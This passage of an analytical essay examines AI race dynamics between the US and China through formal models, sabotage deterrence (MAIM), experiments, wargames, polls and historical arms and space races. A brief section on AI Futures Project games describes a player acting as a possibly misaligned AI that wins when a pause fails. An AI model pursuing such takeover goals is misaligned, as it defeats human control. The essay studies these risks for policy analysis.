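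In the 2013 model, a country that expects to copy the winner's system has less to fear from losing, so its enmity is lower. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity. If copying halves both the lead, from 0.4 to 0.2, and the enmity, from 0.5 to 0.25, the safety level stays at 0.8.

The effect of copying depends on when it happens. Theft during development shortens the lead while the race is still open. If the lagging country expects to be able to copy the finished system, losing the race is easier to accept. Perfect security would protect the lead that gives the leader time to be cautious, but it could also make the lagging country more desperate. And if a lead of a few months is decisive, as Aschenbrenner thinks it could be, the prospect of a copy a year later would do little to reassure the lagging country.

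### Giving models away and putting AI to use

Publishing a model's weights costs a laggard less than it would cost the leader, because fewer customers would pay for a second-best model. A free model can win over developers who would otherwise depend on the leader, and it limits what the leader can charge. If this makes first place less profitable, Gan's results suggest that companies would slow down. But the leader could instead speed up to stay ahead of the free model. The country that publishes the weights cannot take them back, and its rivals can use them too.

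A country can also try to benefit more from AI than the country that leads in building it. James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND volume, thinks the most important military benefits of AGI may go to whichever country uses it to make its arms industry radically more efficient. That requires solving political and organizational problems, which probably depend more on a country's society and government than on its AI. One of his examples of early use is Azerbaijan, which conquered Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones, many of them bought from Turkey and Israel.

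Mueller assumes that AGI will take more than a few years to spread through major economies and armed forces. That delay would give a lagging country time to catch up, and a government that expects it has less reason to take risks now. The strategy fails if AI improves itself so quickly that the leader pulls out of reach before anyone has finished adopting the earlier systems.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

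A laggard can also slow the leader down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build a strategy on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* sets out the reasoning:

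1. A country that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it or loses control.
2. If it keeps control, it can threaten its rivals' security. If it loses control, every country is in danger.
3. Its rivals are worse off in both cases, so they have a reason to stop the project.
4. They can threaten to sabotage it, for example through cyberattacks.
5. The threat alone may be enough to deter the project.

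Under this regime, a leader gains little by hurrying, since a bigger lead brings it closer to the point where its rivals strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see this as an advantage over racing, because deterrence slows both sides. Sabotage also avoids a weakness in Tan's account of deterrence, which is that a shared disaster does not affect the choice between going first and going second. A threat to wreck the leader's data centres falls on the leader alone, and in Tan's model a private loss of this kind delays deployment.

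Unlike nuclear retaliation, which can come after an attack, sabotage under MAIM has to come before the rival's project succeeds. The threat therefore works only if the lagging country can see the project, recognize when to act and do enough damage.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that seeing a rival's progress is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Satellite photos can show a data centre, but not whether the company inside has found a much better algorithm. Mueller also expects outsiders to have trouble monitoring progress precisely. Hendrycks and colleagues do not assume that rivals can already see enough. According to AI Frontiers, their plan calls for mutual observation, communication and verification. But a leader that lets its rival watch closely may also make its work easier to copy.

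*Refining MAIM* (2025) was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international ban enforced, if necessary, by airstrikes on data centres. The essay identifies a key assumption of such schemes, which is that rivals can detect a level of progress at which intervention would still prevent smarter-than-human AI. If rivals draw the line at every large training run, ordinary commercial work could provoke an attack. If they wait until AI is improving itself, they may have only weeks to respond. Mueller adds that an explicit red line makes a threat more credible but also lets the opponent see how close it can safely come.

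Small acts of sabotage are easier to hide but usually do less damage. Mueller doubts that a few limited strikes could cripple an AI industry as large as America's, and American companies could spread their facilities across allied countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI will improve surveillance and security so much that covert sabotage becomes impossible. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable.

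Hendrycks and Khoja (*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, 2025) reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They expect capable countries to threaten sabotage anyway, and want measures that make those threats promote stability. The original plan treats physical attacks as a last resort. It also includes building data centres in rural areas so that an attack would not kill civilians.

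This reply is persuasive about motive, but a country can badly want to stop its rival and still discover the project too late. Even an uncertain threat of sabotage could have some effect, though, because a leading country that saw a one-in-three chance of losing its main data centres would have a good reason to negotiate.

### Attacking before it is too late

If threats do not stop the leading country, the lagging country may consider a preventive attack, which means using force now because it expects to be worse off later. Mueller lists laboratories, chip factories, power supplies and researchers among the possible targets. The methods range from cyberattacks and assassination to missiles.

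He argues that the AI race would cause such an attack only if it gave leaders a new reason to use force and they concluded that attacking was better than living with the alternative. He compares a Chinese government facing decisive defeat in the race to Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He thinks leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than what it can really do. A country that already had AGI might also attack to keep others from getting it.

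Fearon thinks a lagging country with well-protected nuclear forces could lose the AI race without becoming vulnerable to conquest. An attacker with AGI would have to destroy nearly all of the country's nuclear weapons at the first attempt, without ever testing the plan under real conditions. The country could make this harder by moving its launchers at random, building decoys, and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. A perfect missile defence would be harder still, because the country could use missiles that change course unpredictably or smuggle bombs into ports.

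He allows that AGI could still harm nuclear stability. A country that felt its deterrent weakening might build more weapons or adopt riskier ways of controlling them, and each side's fear of a first strike could make a crisis more dangerous. His argument would reassure a lagging country only if its leaders believed it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, warns in the same volume that a country might feel it must strike first if it thinks a rival is close to neutralizing its deterrent.

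The leader can respond in several ways, and Mueller shows that they interfere with one another:

- It can protect its facilities. This is expensive and may slow its research, and an attacker can choose whatever remains exposed.
- It can threaten retaliation. Nuclear arsenals may discourage a large attack on American or Chinese AI, but they are much less useful against a small attack that nobody can trace. Destroying the attacker's own AI industry in return may not be a sufficient threat, because a country that is losing might gladly accept the exchange.
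- It can reassure the laggard by sharing technology, opening its work to inspection, or even leaving its data centres vulnerable. Sharing may reduce fear, but it strengthens the rival, and a vulnerable data centre is by definition a poorly protected one.

The volume's contributors disagree about whether haste makes this danger worse. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greater risk is a long period in which nobody knows who is close to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage replies that competition at this speed already leads developers to cut corners. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, and a close race gives both sides a reason to avoid it.

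### Bargaining for a halt

A laggard that expects to lose should welcome a halt, but a simple freeze would keep it in second place. It would gain more from the pacing arrangement that Fudenberg and Koh describe, in which the leader waits while the laggard catches up. Catching up adds no danger in their model, where the risk depends only on the most advanced system. But the laggard has to do it quickly, or the leader may decide that waiting is not worthwhile.

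Their results also show why a cheater would value secrecy. Suppose the safety threshold advances at half the full speed, and rivals see each other's progress only after a delay of one unit of time. A competitor that races in secret builds a lead of 0.5 before the other can react. If a rival's progress reduces profit at a rate of 1, the cheater's later profits are about 65 percent higher than if its rival had kept up. With a delay of 0.1, they are only about 5 percent higher. If the danger of racing is great enough, however, pacing can be sustained whatever the delay.

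Tan is less optimistic about inspection near the end of a race. When both countries are far from AGI, inspection shows them that they can take their time. But a laggard that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line, so it leaves out this rush.

Tan proposes combining inspection with a guaranteed share of the prize for the loser. In the earlier example with D at 10, eliminating the suicide region would require a share of about 45 percent, and the required share approaches half as the possible disaster grows. A leader confident of winning is unlikely to offer that much voluntarily. It might offer more if the laggard could credibly threaten sabotage, so a country may develop the means of attack mainly to improve its bargaining position.

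Any agreement would still be hard to verify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by running it on distinct hardware. This might calm some fears, but it would not stop anyone from building AGI.

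### Smaller powers

Most countries cannot win the race, because they lack the computing power and talent. They cannot easily stop it either. Few could mount a large military strike on American or Chinese data centres. Cyberattacks and sabotage by hired agents are cheaper, but a small country that used them would risk retaliation from a much stronger one.

Lagging countries would suffer from a catastrophe as much as the racers, but would get none of the prize unless the winner shared it, so they have some of the strongest reasons to want a halt. Most have little to bargain with, but a few supply something both sides need, as Taiwan does with advanced chips.

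For many lagging countries, the practical choice is to ally with a leader. An ally can gain protection and access to advanced models. In return, it can host backup data centres, which make the leader's industry harder to destroy. Mueller thinks the United States may find it easier than China would to reassure and reward other countries. He also suggests that an American-led group might worry Beijing less if the allies could restrain Washington, though Washington would have to give them some real influence.

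Nuclear weapons could also protect a lagging country. Fearon argues that even an extraordinary arms industry would not give the leader much ability to conquer or coerce North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. A country without them lacks this protection, and AGI could make conventional forces better at taking its territory. If it came to doubt that its protector would defend it, it would have a new reason to build a bomb.

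## What games, simulations and surveys show

Researchers use experiments and games to put people in a race and record what they choose. They also survey the public about how much speed people would give up for safety.

### A laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to play a simple version of the race. Han also helped write the 2019 model in which developers imitate whoever is doing well, and the Future of Life Institute gave him a grant to study the subject.

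Two players each run a company. In every round, each player chooses between safe development, which moves them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moves them 1.5 steps and earns 1.4 points more. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the average game lasts nine rounds. Whoever has moved further wins 100 points, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they tie. Only a winner can suffer a setback, which wipes out everything that player earned in the game. The probability of a setback is the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

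The experiment's formulas give the following average earnings, in points, for a player who makes the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Safe, rival safe | Safe, rival unsafe | Unsafe, rival safe | Unsafe, rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 5 | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 5 | 12 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, unsafe development gives a player a higher payoff whatever the rival does, and two players who both develop unsafely do slightly better than two who both develop safely. At 60 or 90 percent, a player who must make one choice for the whole game does best by matching the rival's choice. Roussel and colleagues found a similar pattern between equal countries, which could settle into either both racing or both pausing.

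The rules also strongly reward a little recklessness. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival always plays safe. A single unsafe choice raises a player's average earnings from 59 to 99 points, despite a 10 percent risk of losing everything. The player wins by only half a step, but the whole prize goes to whoever is ahead by any margin, as in the 2013 model. This incentive could explain much of the unsafe play in the experiment, even if players had no fear of falling behind.

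The final analysis covers 338 people. From the second round on, they chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered predictions in advance that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that players' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task would affect their choices, but neither prediction held.

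The higher figure in the 10 percent group is hard to interpret. The researchers added that group later, after players did not behave as the first model predicted. About 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. In regressions that account for nationality and who played whom, the difference between the groups is not statistically significant.

The finding in the paper's title comes from unplanned analyses. When both players had chosen safety in the previous round, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This estimate is barely significant at the usual threshold, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first choice. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the same regression shows a weak opposite pattern, in which those who were ahead were more likely to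 make another.

A player who expects to lose also has a reason to be reckless in this game, because the loser faces no setback and gets the extra 1.4 points per round without risk. A real country that fell behind and cut precautions could still suffer from a disaster that it or its rival caused.

The evidence of imitation is much clearer. The odds that a player chose unsafe development were roughly twice as high if their rival had just done so. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading this as cause and effect, because each choice depends on the whole history of the game. But if people do copy their rivals, restraint could spread just as recklessness does, which is what pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model requires.

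The researchers also simulated a population in which players copy successful strategies. When the pressure to copy is strong, the most successful strategy at 90 percent risk is to start safely and then match the rival. The real participants were much less careful, and the simulation fits their choices best when it includes a lot of randomness.

The experiment cannot show how much of the recklessness came from competition, because every participant had a rival. Testing that would require a comparison group of people working towards a target alone. The experiment also left out the main danger in the argument about AGI, which is that recklessness could cause a disaster for other people.

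### People playing governments

Tabletop exercises are less controlled than laboratory experiments but can use players who know the subject. Players take the roles of governments or companies and talk through a crisis that the organizers have written. In Intelligence Rising, they represent the United States, China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years.

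Facilitators who have watched that many games can recognize recurring strategies. But their impressions are a poor measure of how often players cooperate, steal or sabotage, because a dramatic betrayal is easier to remember than an agreement that holds. The game is also designed to simulate a race, so the fact that players race is weak evidence that governments would.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose judgements Gan used, runs games that can last six hours or more. One player acts as the AI, whose goals are drawn at random and may or may not be aligned. By one player's account, humans won easily in a game where an unusually worried and competent American government led an international pause. In another game, the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, but it had much less leverage and the AIs won. Two games are weak evidence, but the contrast makes sense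 if American firms hold most of the world's compute, because a pause without them would not stop most AI development.

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players simulate a meeting of the US National Security Council's most senior members and must recommend a response to the president. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 two-hour sessions by late 2025. They covered nine scenarios and took more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 players per session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations in total.

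Many of these sessions are about dangers other than a race. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, describe ten exercises on an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants drawn from senior officials, analysts and subject experts. The scenario closest to the race argument is "Two Moonshots", which RAND ran six times. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report how it went:

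1. American intelligence agencies tell the players that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months.
2. The players discuss how the United States should respond.
3. A leading American company then claims that it has already reached AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation. They also considered giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. But they disagreed on whether to race. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass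 the government's normal procedures.

Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree about the same things. The exercise suggests that even a report of a huge Chinese programme would not settle these disagreements, at least among people with time to argue. It is less informative about whether such a report makes officials careless, because every group received one. RAND could test this by giving some groups the same crisis with a smaller Chinese programme, or none.

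The players also all played the American side, so they could not learn how China would respond to an offer of restraint. *Red Kraken*, an exercise that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran in July 2026, did include an opponent. Members of two House committees played Washington, and an AI agent played Beijing in a cyber crisis set in 2027. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. An opponent trained on past hacking may help players practice defending against hackers, but it is a poor guide to whether Chinese leaders would accept a pause.

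Players in all these exercises know that nothing real is at stake. That could make them more reckless, since nobody dies if they are wrong, or more cooperative, since they will not have to defend a concession to China before voters or Congress.

### What the public says it wants

American polls mostly find that people prefer safety to speed, though the size of the majority depends on the options offered. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports on a poll Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt. In that poll, 80 percent wanted the government to keep its safety and data-security rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Only 9 percent wanted AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules.

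Neither option mentions China, and the cautious one includes data security, which people may want for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Opinion may also be changing as people become more familiar with AI. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that AI use and self-reported knowledge rose significantly in a year.

Mentioning China changes some answers. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, found that 19 percent of people wanted policies for developing AI as quickly as possible. After they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, the share rose to 33 percent, but 50 percent still preferred limits.

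Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026, a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if that meant potentially giving up the lead to China. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats were, but more Republicans supported it than opposed it. In March 2025, the company had found a similar majority among 2,299 registered voters when the stated drawback was that American companies would become less competitive.

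Some survey questions are worded in ways that favor caution. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, asked voters in 2024 to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach" and moving "as fast as possible to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". According to TIME, 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. But the question described that approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so even someone who badly wanted to beat China could have chosen it.

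People may support both competition and cooperation with China when a survey lets them. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), Americans weakly agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". They also weakly agreed that it should cooperate with China to avoid such a race, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages".

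Support for American leadership is therefore compatible with support for safety rules. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* used a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest), and concluded that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a race for dominance. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found less enthusiasm, with 43 percent calling it extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in developing AI. Respondents can rate leadership as important without considering any trade-offs, whereas Change Research asked voters what they would give up for it.

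Pew also found that Americans are three times as likely to say that China has the more advanced AI as to say that the United States does, but many are unsure. If believing they are behind were enough to make people reckless, American voters should be more willing to drop safety rules than these polls suggest, although voters do not decide how long a company tests a model.

Evidence from China is thinner. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* reports that students at leading universities strongly support regulation and are optimistic about the technology. The students tended to think that safe AI requires cooperation between China and the United States, while about 26 percent expected AI to develop safely with or without it. They do not seem eager for a race, but they would not be the ones deciding whether to pursue one.

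The same students ranked misaligned AI as the least likely cause of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. The ranking does not show how likely they think each of these is. But if China's leaders share this view, they would have less reason to agree to a joint pause.

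## What earlier technology races show

The people who built the first atomic bombs, missiles and spacecraft faced real consequences, unlike players in a tabletop exercise. Historians can now compare what those builders believed about their rivals with what the rivals were doing. A few famous cases cannot establish a general rule, but we can use each to test one part of the race argument.

### The Manhattan Project without a German rival

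The United States began its atomic bomb programme largely because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that German bombs might fall in 1943, a year before American ones were due. Compton had no intelligence about German work, according to Restricted Data, a blog by the historian Alex Wellerstein. He assumed that German scientists knew what the Americans knew. He was right, but the Germans had concluded that a bomb would take an immense effort that they could hardly manage. They lowered its priority at about the time the Americans sped up their own work.

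American leaders took more than two years to accept this:

- By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was going nowhere.
- In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he could not accept this as final while any doubt remained.
- In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was describing the race in the past tense.
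- In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of an Allied mission searching for the German programme, found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb. Years later he called this evidence "irrefutable", as the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* records, but at the time he wanted further confirmation.

Groves was not fully convinced until the spring of 1945. The first bomb test followed in July, and in August the United States used the weapon against Japan, which had no bomb of its own.

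Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the project's laboratory at Los Alamos in December 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, he writes that his work lost its purpose once he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. When he asked colleagues why they stayed, the most common answer was that they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought the majority were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

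His biographer, Andrew Brown, however, argues that the British pushed Rotblat out, according to Wellerstein (2012) in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. They were in a dispute with Groves over French scientists and wanted to simplify matters by removing all non-British members from their team. Rotblat himself warned readers that he had left out personal elements. His departure is therefore weaker evidence about conscience than the legend suggests, but the project did continue without the rival that had justified it.

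The bomb project continued partly out of habit, but officials had also found new reasons for it. The war with Japan was still going on, and Rotblat recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Groves also thought a German bomb so unacceptable that even a small chance of one justified pressing on, and no intelligence report could rule one out. A government that feared a secret Chinese AGI programme could reason in the same way.

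### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, many Americans believed that it was also pulling ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The supposed "missile gap" became an issue in the 1960 presidential election. The forecasts were far too high:

| Who estimated, and when | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|
| Air Force, late 1957 | 500 in 1960 |
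| CIA, late 1957 | 100 in 1960 |
| CIA, early 1960 | 36 by the end of 1960 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | About 50 in mid-1961 |
| Joint intelligence estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |

The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* says the Soviet Union had deployed two ICBMs by the end of 1960, while Day's *Of myths and missiles* says it had four during the controversy. The United States never had fewer ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union during the supposed missile gap.

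The error came partly from what a CIA history of the controversy (1975) calls "an information gap of major proportions", which spies, intercepted communications and photographs did not close until late 1961. Politicians also treated analysts' forecasts of how many missiles the Soviet Union could build as forecasts of how many it would build. The Defense Department did not start giving Congress a probable number until January 1960.

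Several parties gained from a high estimate of Soviet missile numbers. The Air Force wanted missiles, and John F. Kennedy wanted to attack the Republicans' record on defence. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power. But self-interest does not fully explain why the Air Force kept to its high estimate after better evidence arrived. In its dissent, printed in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), the Air Force wrongly inferred a large missile force partly from the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy.

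American analysts had earlier underestimated Soviet progress. According to a University of Maryland dissertation by Houghton, the consensus was that the Soviet Union would not have an atomic bomb before 1953, but it tested one in 1949. These cases suggest that when a rival works in secret, estimates of its progress can be wrong in either direction, by years or by a factor of ten or more. In the formal models, a competitor's caution depends on how large it believes the gap is, so errors of this size could matter more than the gap itself.

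### Two spacecraft and a plutonium works

On 27 January 1967 a fire killed three American astronauts during a launch-pad rehearsal for the first crewed Apollo flight. Pure oxygen filled the cabin, which contained a lot of flammable material, and the hatch took at least 90 seconds to open. NASA had not classified the test as hazardous, so no rescue or medical team was standing by.

The record of the Moon race shows signs of haste. American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* reports that the manufacturer delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering orders unfinished, and that test crews then worked around the clock for five months, stopping only for Christmas and New Year's Day. The *New York Times* and Senator William Fulbright blamed the fire on the goal of reaching the Moon by 1970.

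The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) attributes the Apollo 1 fire to overconfidence after years of safe tests with pure oxygen. NASA had considered a quick-opening hatch, but worried that it might open by accident in space. The committee defended the target date for the Moon landing as essential to good management, but insisted that safety should come first. Two of its members, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, added that missing the date would be no disaster.

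A footnote in the same report complicates the committee's verdict. James Webb, the head of NASA, testified that the redesigned capsule included some changes based on knowledge the agency already had at the time of the fire, "which we could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". He then mentioned the removal of combustible material. The schedule made known weaknesses harder to fix, but it probably wasn't why people overlooked the danger of fire, since the earlier Mercury and Gemini craft had used the same atmosphere without trouble.

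The Soviet case is clearer. In April 1967, Vladimir Komarov died on the first crewed flight of the Soyuz spacecraft. All three uncrewed test flights had gone badly. One craft was lost on re-entry, one launch attempt ended in an explosion that wrecked the pad, and the third craft came down with a hole in its heat shield. The historian Asif Siddiqi writes in The Space Review's *Fifty years later* that most of the engineers still recommended going straight to a crewed flight. The Space Review also reports that nine days before launch, technical chiefs reported at least 101 anomalies in Soyuz 1 and the second craft that was to join it. Nikolai Kamanin, who trained the cosmonauts, wrote in his diary that he lacked confidence in the flight but did not have strong enough grounds to object.

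Siddiqi blames political pressure to fly in time for Soviet anniversaries, the wish to regain the lead in space, and managers who discouraged dissent. No Soviet cosmonaut had flown for two years, while NASA had completed ten Gemini missions. Vasily Mishin, the chief designer, complained bitterly in 1990 about officials who shouted at engineers to hurry, but denied that deadlines had caused any errors. The commission of inquiry looked at the hardware and concluded, according to RussianSpaceWeb, that the braking parachute had not pulled hard enough to drag the main parachute out of its container. Another uncrewed flight might have exposed this fault, but it may not have occurred every time.

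In March, Kamanin had told Polish radio that unnecessary haste had killed the Apollo astronauts and that the Soviets were not in such a hurry, but knowing about the American accident did not make the Soviets more careful.

The Soviet Union took this gamble when it was behind, which fits the models in which a laggard has less to lose. But it had also taken great risks when it was ahead, such as attempting the first spacewalk in 1965 without first completing a fully successful test flight.

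The Mayak plutonium works in the Urals did far more harm than either spacecraft. The Soviet government built it after the war to break the American nuclear monopoly. In January 1949 leaks forced managers to shut down its first reactor. They could have unloaded the uranium in a way that was safer for the workers, but that would have ruined the fuel. Uranium was scarce and the bomb was urgent, so they had people remove it by hand for reuse, and many workers received heavy doses of radiation. This is close to the choice in the formal models, where a competitor knowingly gives up safety for speed.

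The plant also poured radioactive waste into the Techa River, where villagers downstream got their water. In 1957 the cooling system on a waste tank failed and the tank exploded, and the authorities moved about 10,000 people from their homes. It is harder to say how far the race caused the explosion. The Soviet Union had had the bomb for eight years by then, which was enough time to improve the tanks. Secrecy and indifference to the victims, which continued after the rush to build the first bomb, are at least as plausible as causes.

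### What Klaus Fuchs saved the Soviet Union

Soviet atomic espionage is the best-known case of a lagging country using stolen knowledge to advance. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked on the atomic bomb in Britain and at Los Alamos. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* states that he admitted spying for the Soviets since 1942. He received the maximum sentence of 14 years in prison.

Estimates of the time Fuchs saved the Soviet bomb program are fairly similar. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a range of six months to two years. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that some experts estimate one to two years. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) recounts a conversation with Georgy Flerov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet bomb, who said the spies had saved one or two years at most.

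Former Soviet intelligence officers and scientists both had an interest in who got credit for the Soviet bomb. In the 1990s the officers claimed it, and angry scientists published secret records to show what they had achieved themselves. The scientists conceded that the stolen information had helped them avoid dead ends, but said it left many questions for them to solve. Flerov made the most persuasive point, which is that the Soviet Union still had to build its own reactors and explosives and make its own plutonium, at Mayak, and stolen documents could not replace that work.

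The Soviets tested their first bomb about four years after the Americans tested theirs. If espionage saved them six months to two years, they would otherwise have taken four and a half to six years, so it cut the delay by 11 to 33 percent. *Catching Fuchs* calls the saving insignificant beside a confrontation that lasted decades. That is a fair judgement of a race in which being first gave no permanent advantage. However, Aschenbrenner wants the United States to lead in AI by about two years, and a spy as useful as Fuchs could erase most of that lead.

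Espionage could also spread the leader's mistakes. Fuchs passed on information about the hydrogen bomb too, but the design that American scientists were pursuing when he left Los Alamos in 1946 later proved unworkable.

### The copying of IBM's computers

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. At the end of the 1960s the Soviet government decided to build a compatible family with its Eastern European allies, instead of developing one of its own designs. It chose compatibility so that the new machines could run the many programs already written for IBM's computers.

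Copying IBM's System/360 was slow because Soviet engineers had to work with poorer components. By the time the first copies were in production in the early 1970s, IBM was already selling the successor, System/370. Some historians argue that the decision to copy kept the Soviet Union behind. Talented designers spent their careers reconstructing old American products, and original Soviet computer lines lost support.

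The argument is plausible but hard to prove, because the Soviet computer industry had serious problems before it began to copy. It made many incompatible machines, little software and unreliable parts, and its factories faced no competition. A Soviet design made in the same factories might also have fallen behind. Copying also gave the Soviet bloc a common standard and large numbers of usable computers. The harm came less from learning what IBM had done than from giving up most of the alternatives, and a country can copy without giving those up.

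### What carries over to AI

Espionage is potentially much more valuable in AI than it was in the 1940s, because a stolen bomb design still had to be turned into a bomb, while stolen model weights are a finished product that can be copied for almost nothing. Fuchs's case is therefore a better guide to the theft of algorithms, which the thief must still turn into a working model, than to the theft of weights. Even a thief who has the weights needs advanced chips, the nearest equivalent to the plutonium works, to serve many users or train a successor.

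Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments ran the bomb and space programmes. After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA postponed its first crewed Apollo flight from February 1967 to October 1968. It still landed on the Moon first, partly because the Soviet programme had a disaster of its own. But NASA had a single funder that was willing to wait. A company that stopped for 20 months would probably lose customers and staff to competitors in its own country. Anyone can test a released AI model, so a false claim that a rival is ahead, like the missile gap, should be easier to disprove for public models. Unreleased models are still as hard to count as missiles were in 1958.

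NASA could also learn from its accident and redesign the hatch, because the damage was limited to one cabin. Rendall and colleagues worry about a loss of control over AI after which nobody could make such corrections.

The choice of cases is also a problem, because people remember Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1 for the crew members who died, while a hurried programme that went well attracts little attention. An accident under pressure does not prove that competition with a foreign rival caused it. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986 after managers under pressure to keep to a launch schedule overrode engineers' warnings. NASA was no longer in a race to the Moon at the time. A fairer test would be to examine every crewed launch by both countries, including the successful ones, to see whether managers waived more safety objections when the other side had just pulled ahead.

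## How rivalry has figured in American safety decisions

Since 2025, American officials and companies have dropped, weakened, delayed and sometimes strengthened AI safety measures, often citing China as a reason. This is some evidence that rivalry with China changed their decisions, but the argument is popular in Washington, so people also use it to justify things they already wanted. Timing is a useful check, because if fear of China caused a decision, the decision should come after the event that caused the fear.

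An American company that pauses alone can lose ground to both American and Chinese competitors. A rule that binds every American company equally does not change their ranking, so only foreign developers can gain on them. A company that mainly fears its domestic competitors should therefore welcome a common rule, as long as it is not too expensive, while a company that mainly fears China should resist one.

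### The repeal of Biden's order

President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to share safety test results with the government before releasing any model above a certain capability level, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). Donald Trump repealed the order on his first day in office, in January 2025.

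David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, linked the repeal to China. Transformer quotes him as saying that DeepSeek's R1 model showed how competitive the race was, and that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But DeepSeek released R1 on the same day as the repeal, and Trump had pledged to undo Biden's AI safety rules, as the Los Angeles Times' *Trump calls off AI executive order* (2026) notes. R1 made the repeal easier to defend but almost certainly did not cause it, although a more general worry about China could have.

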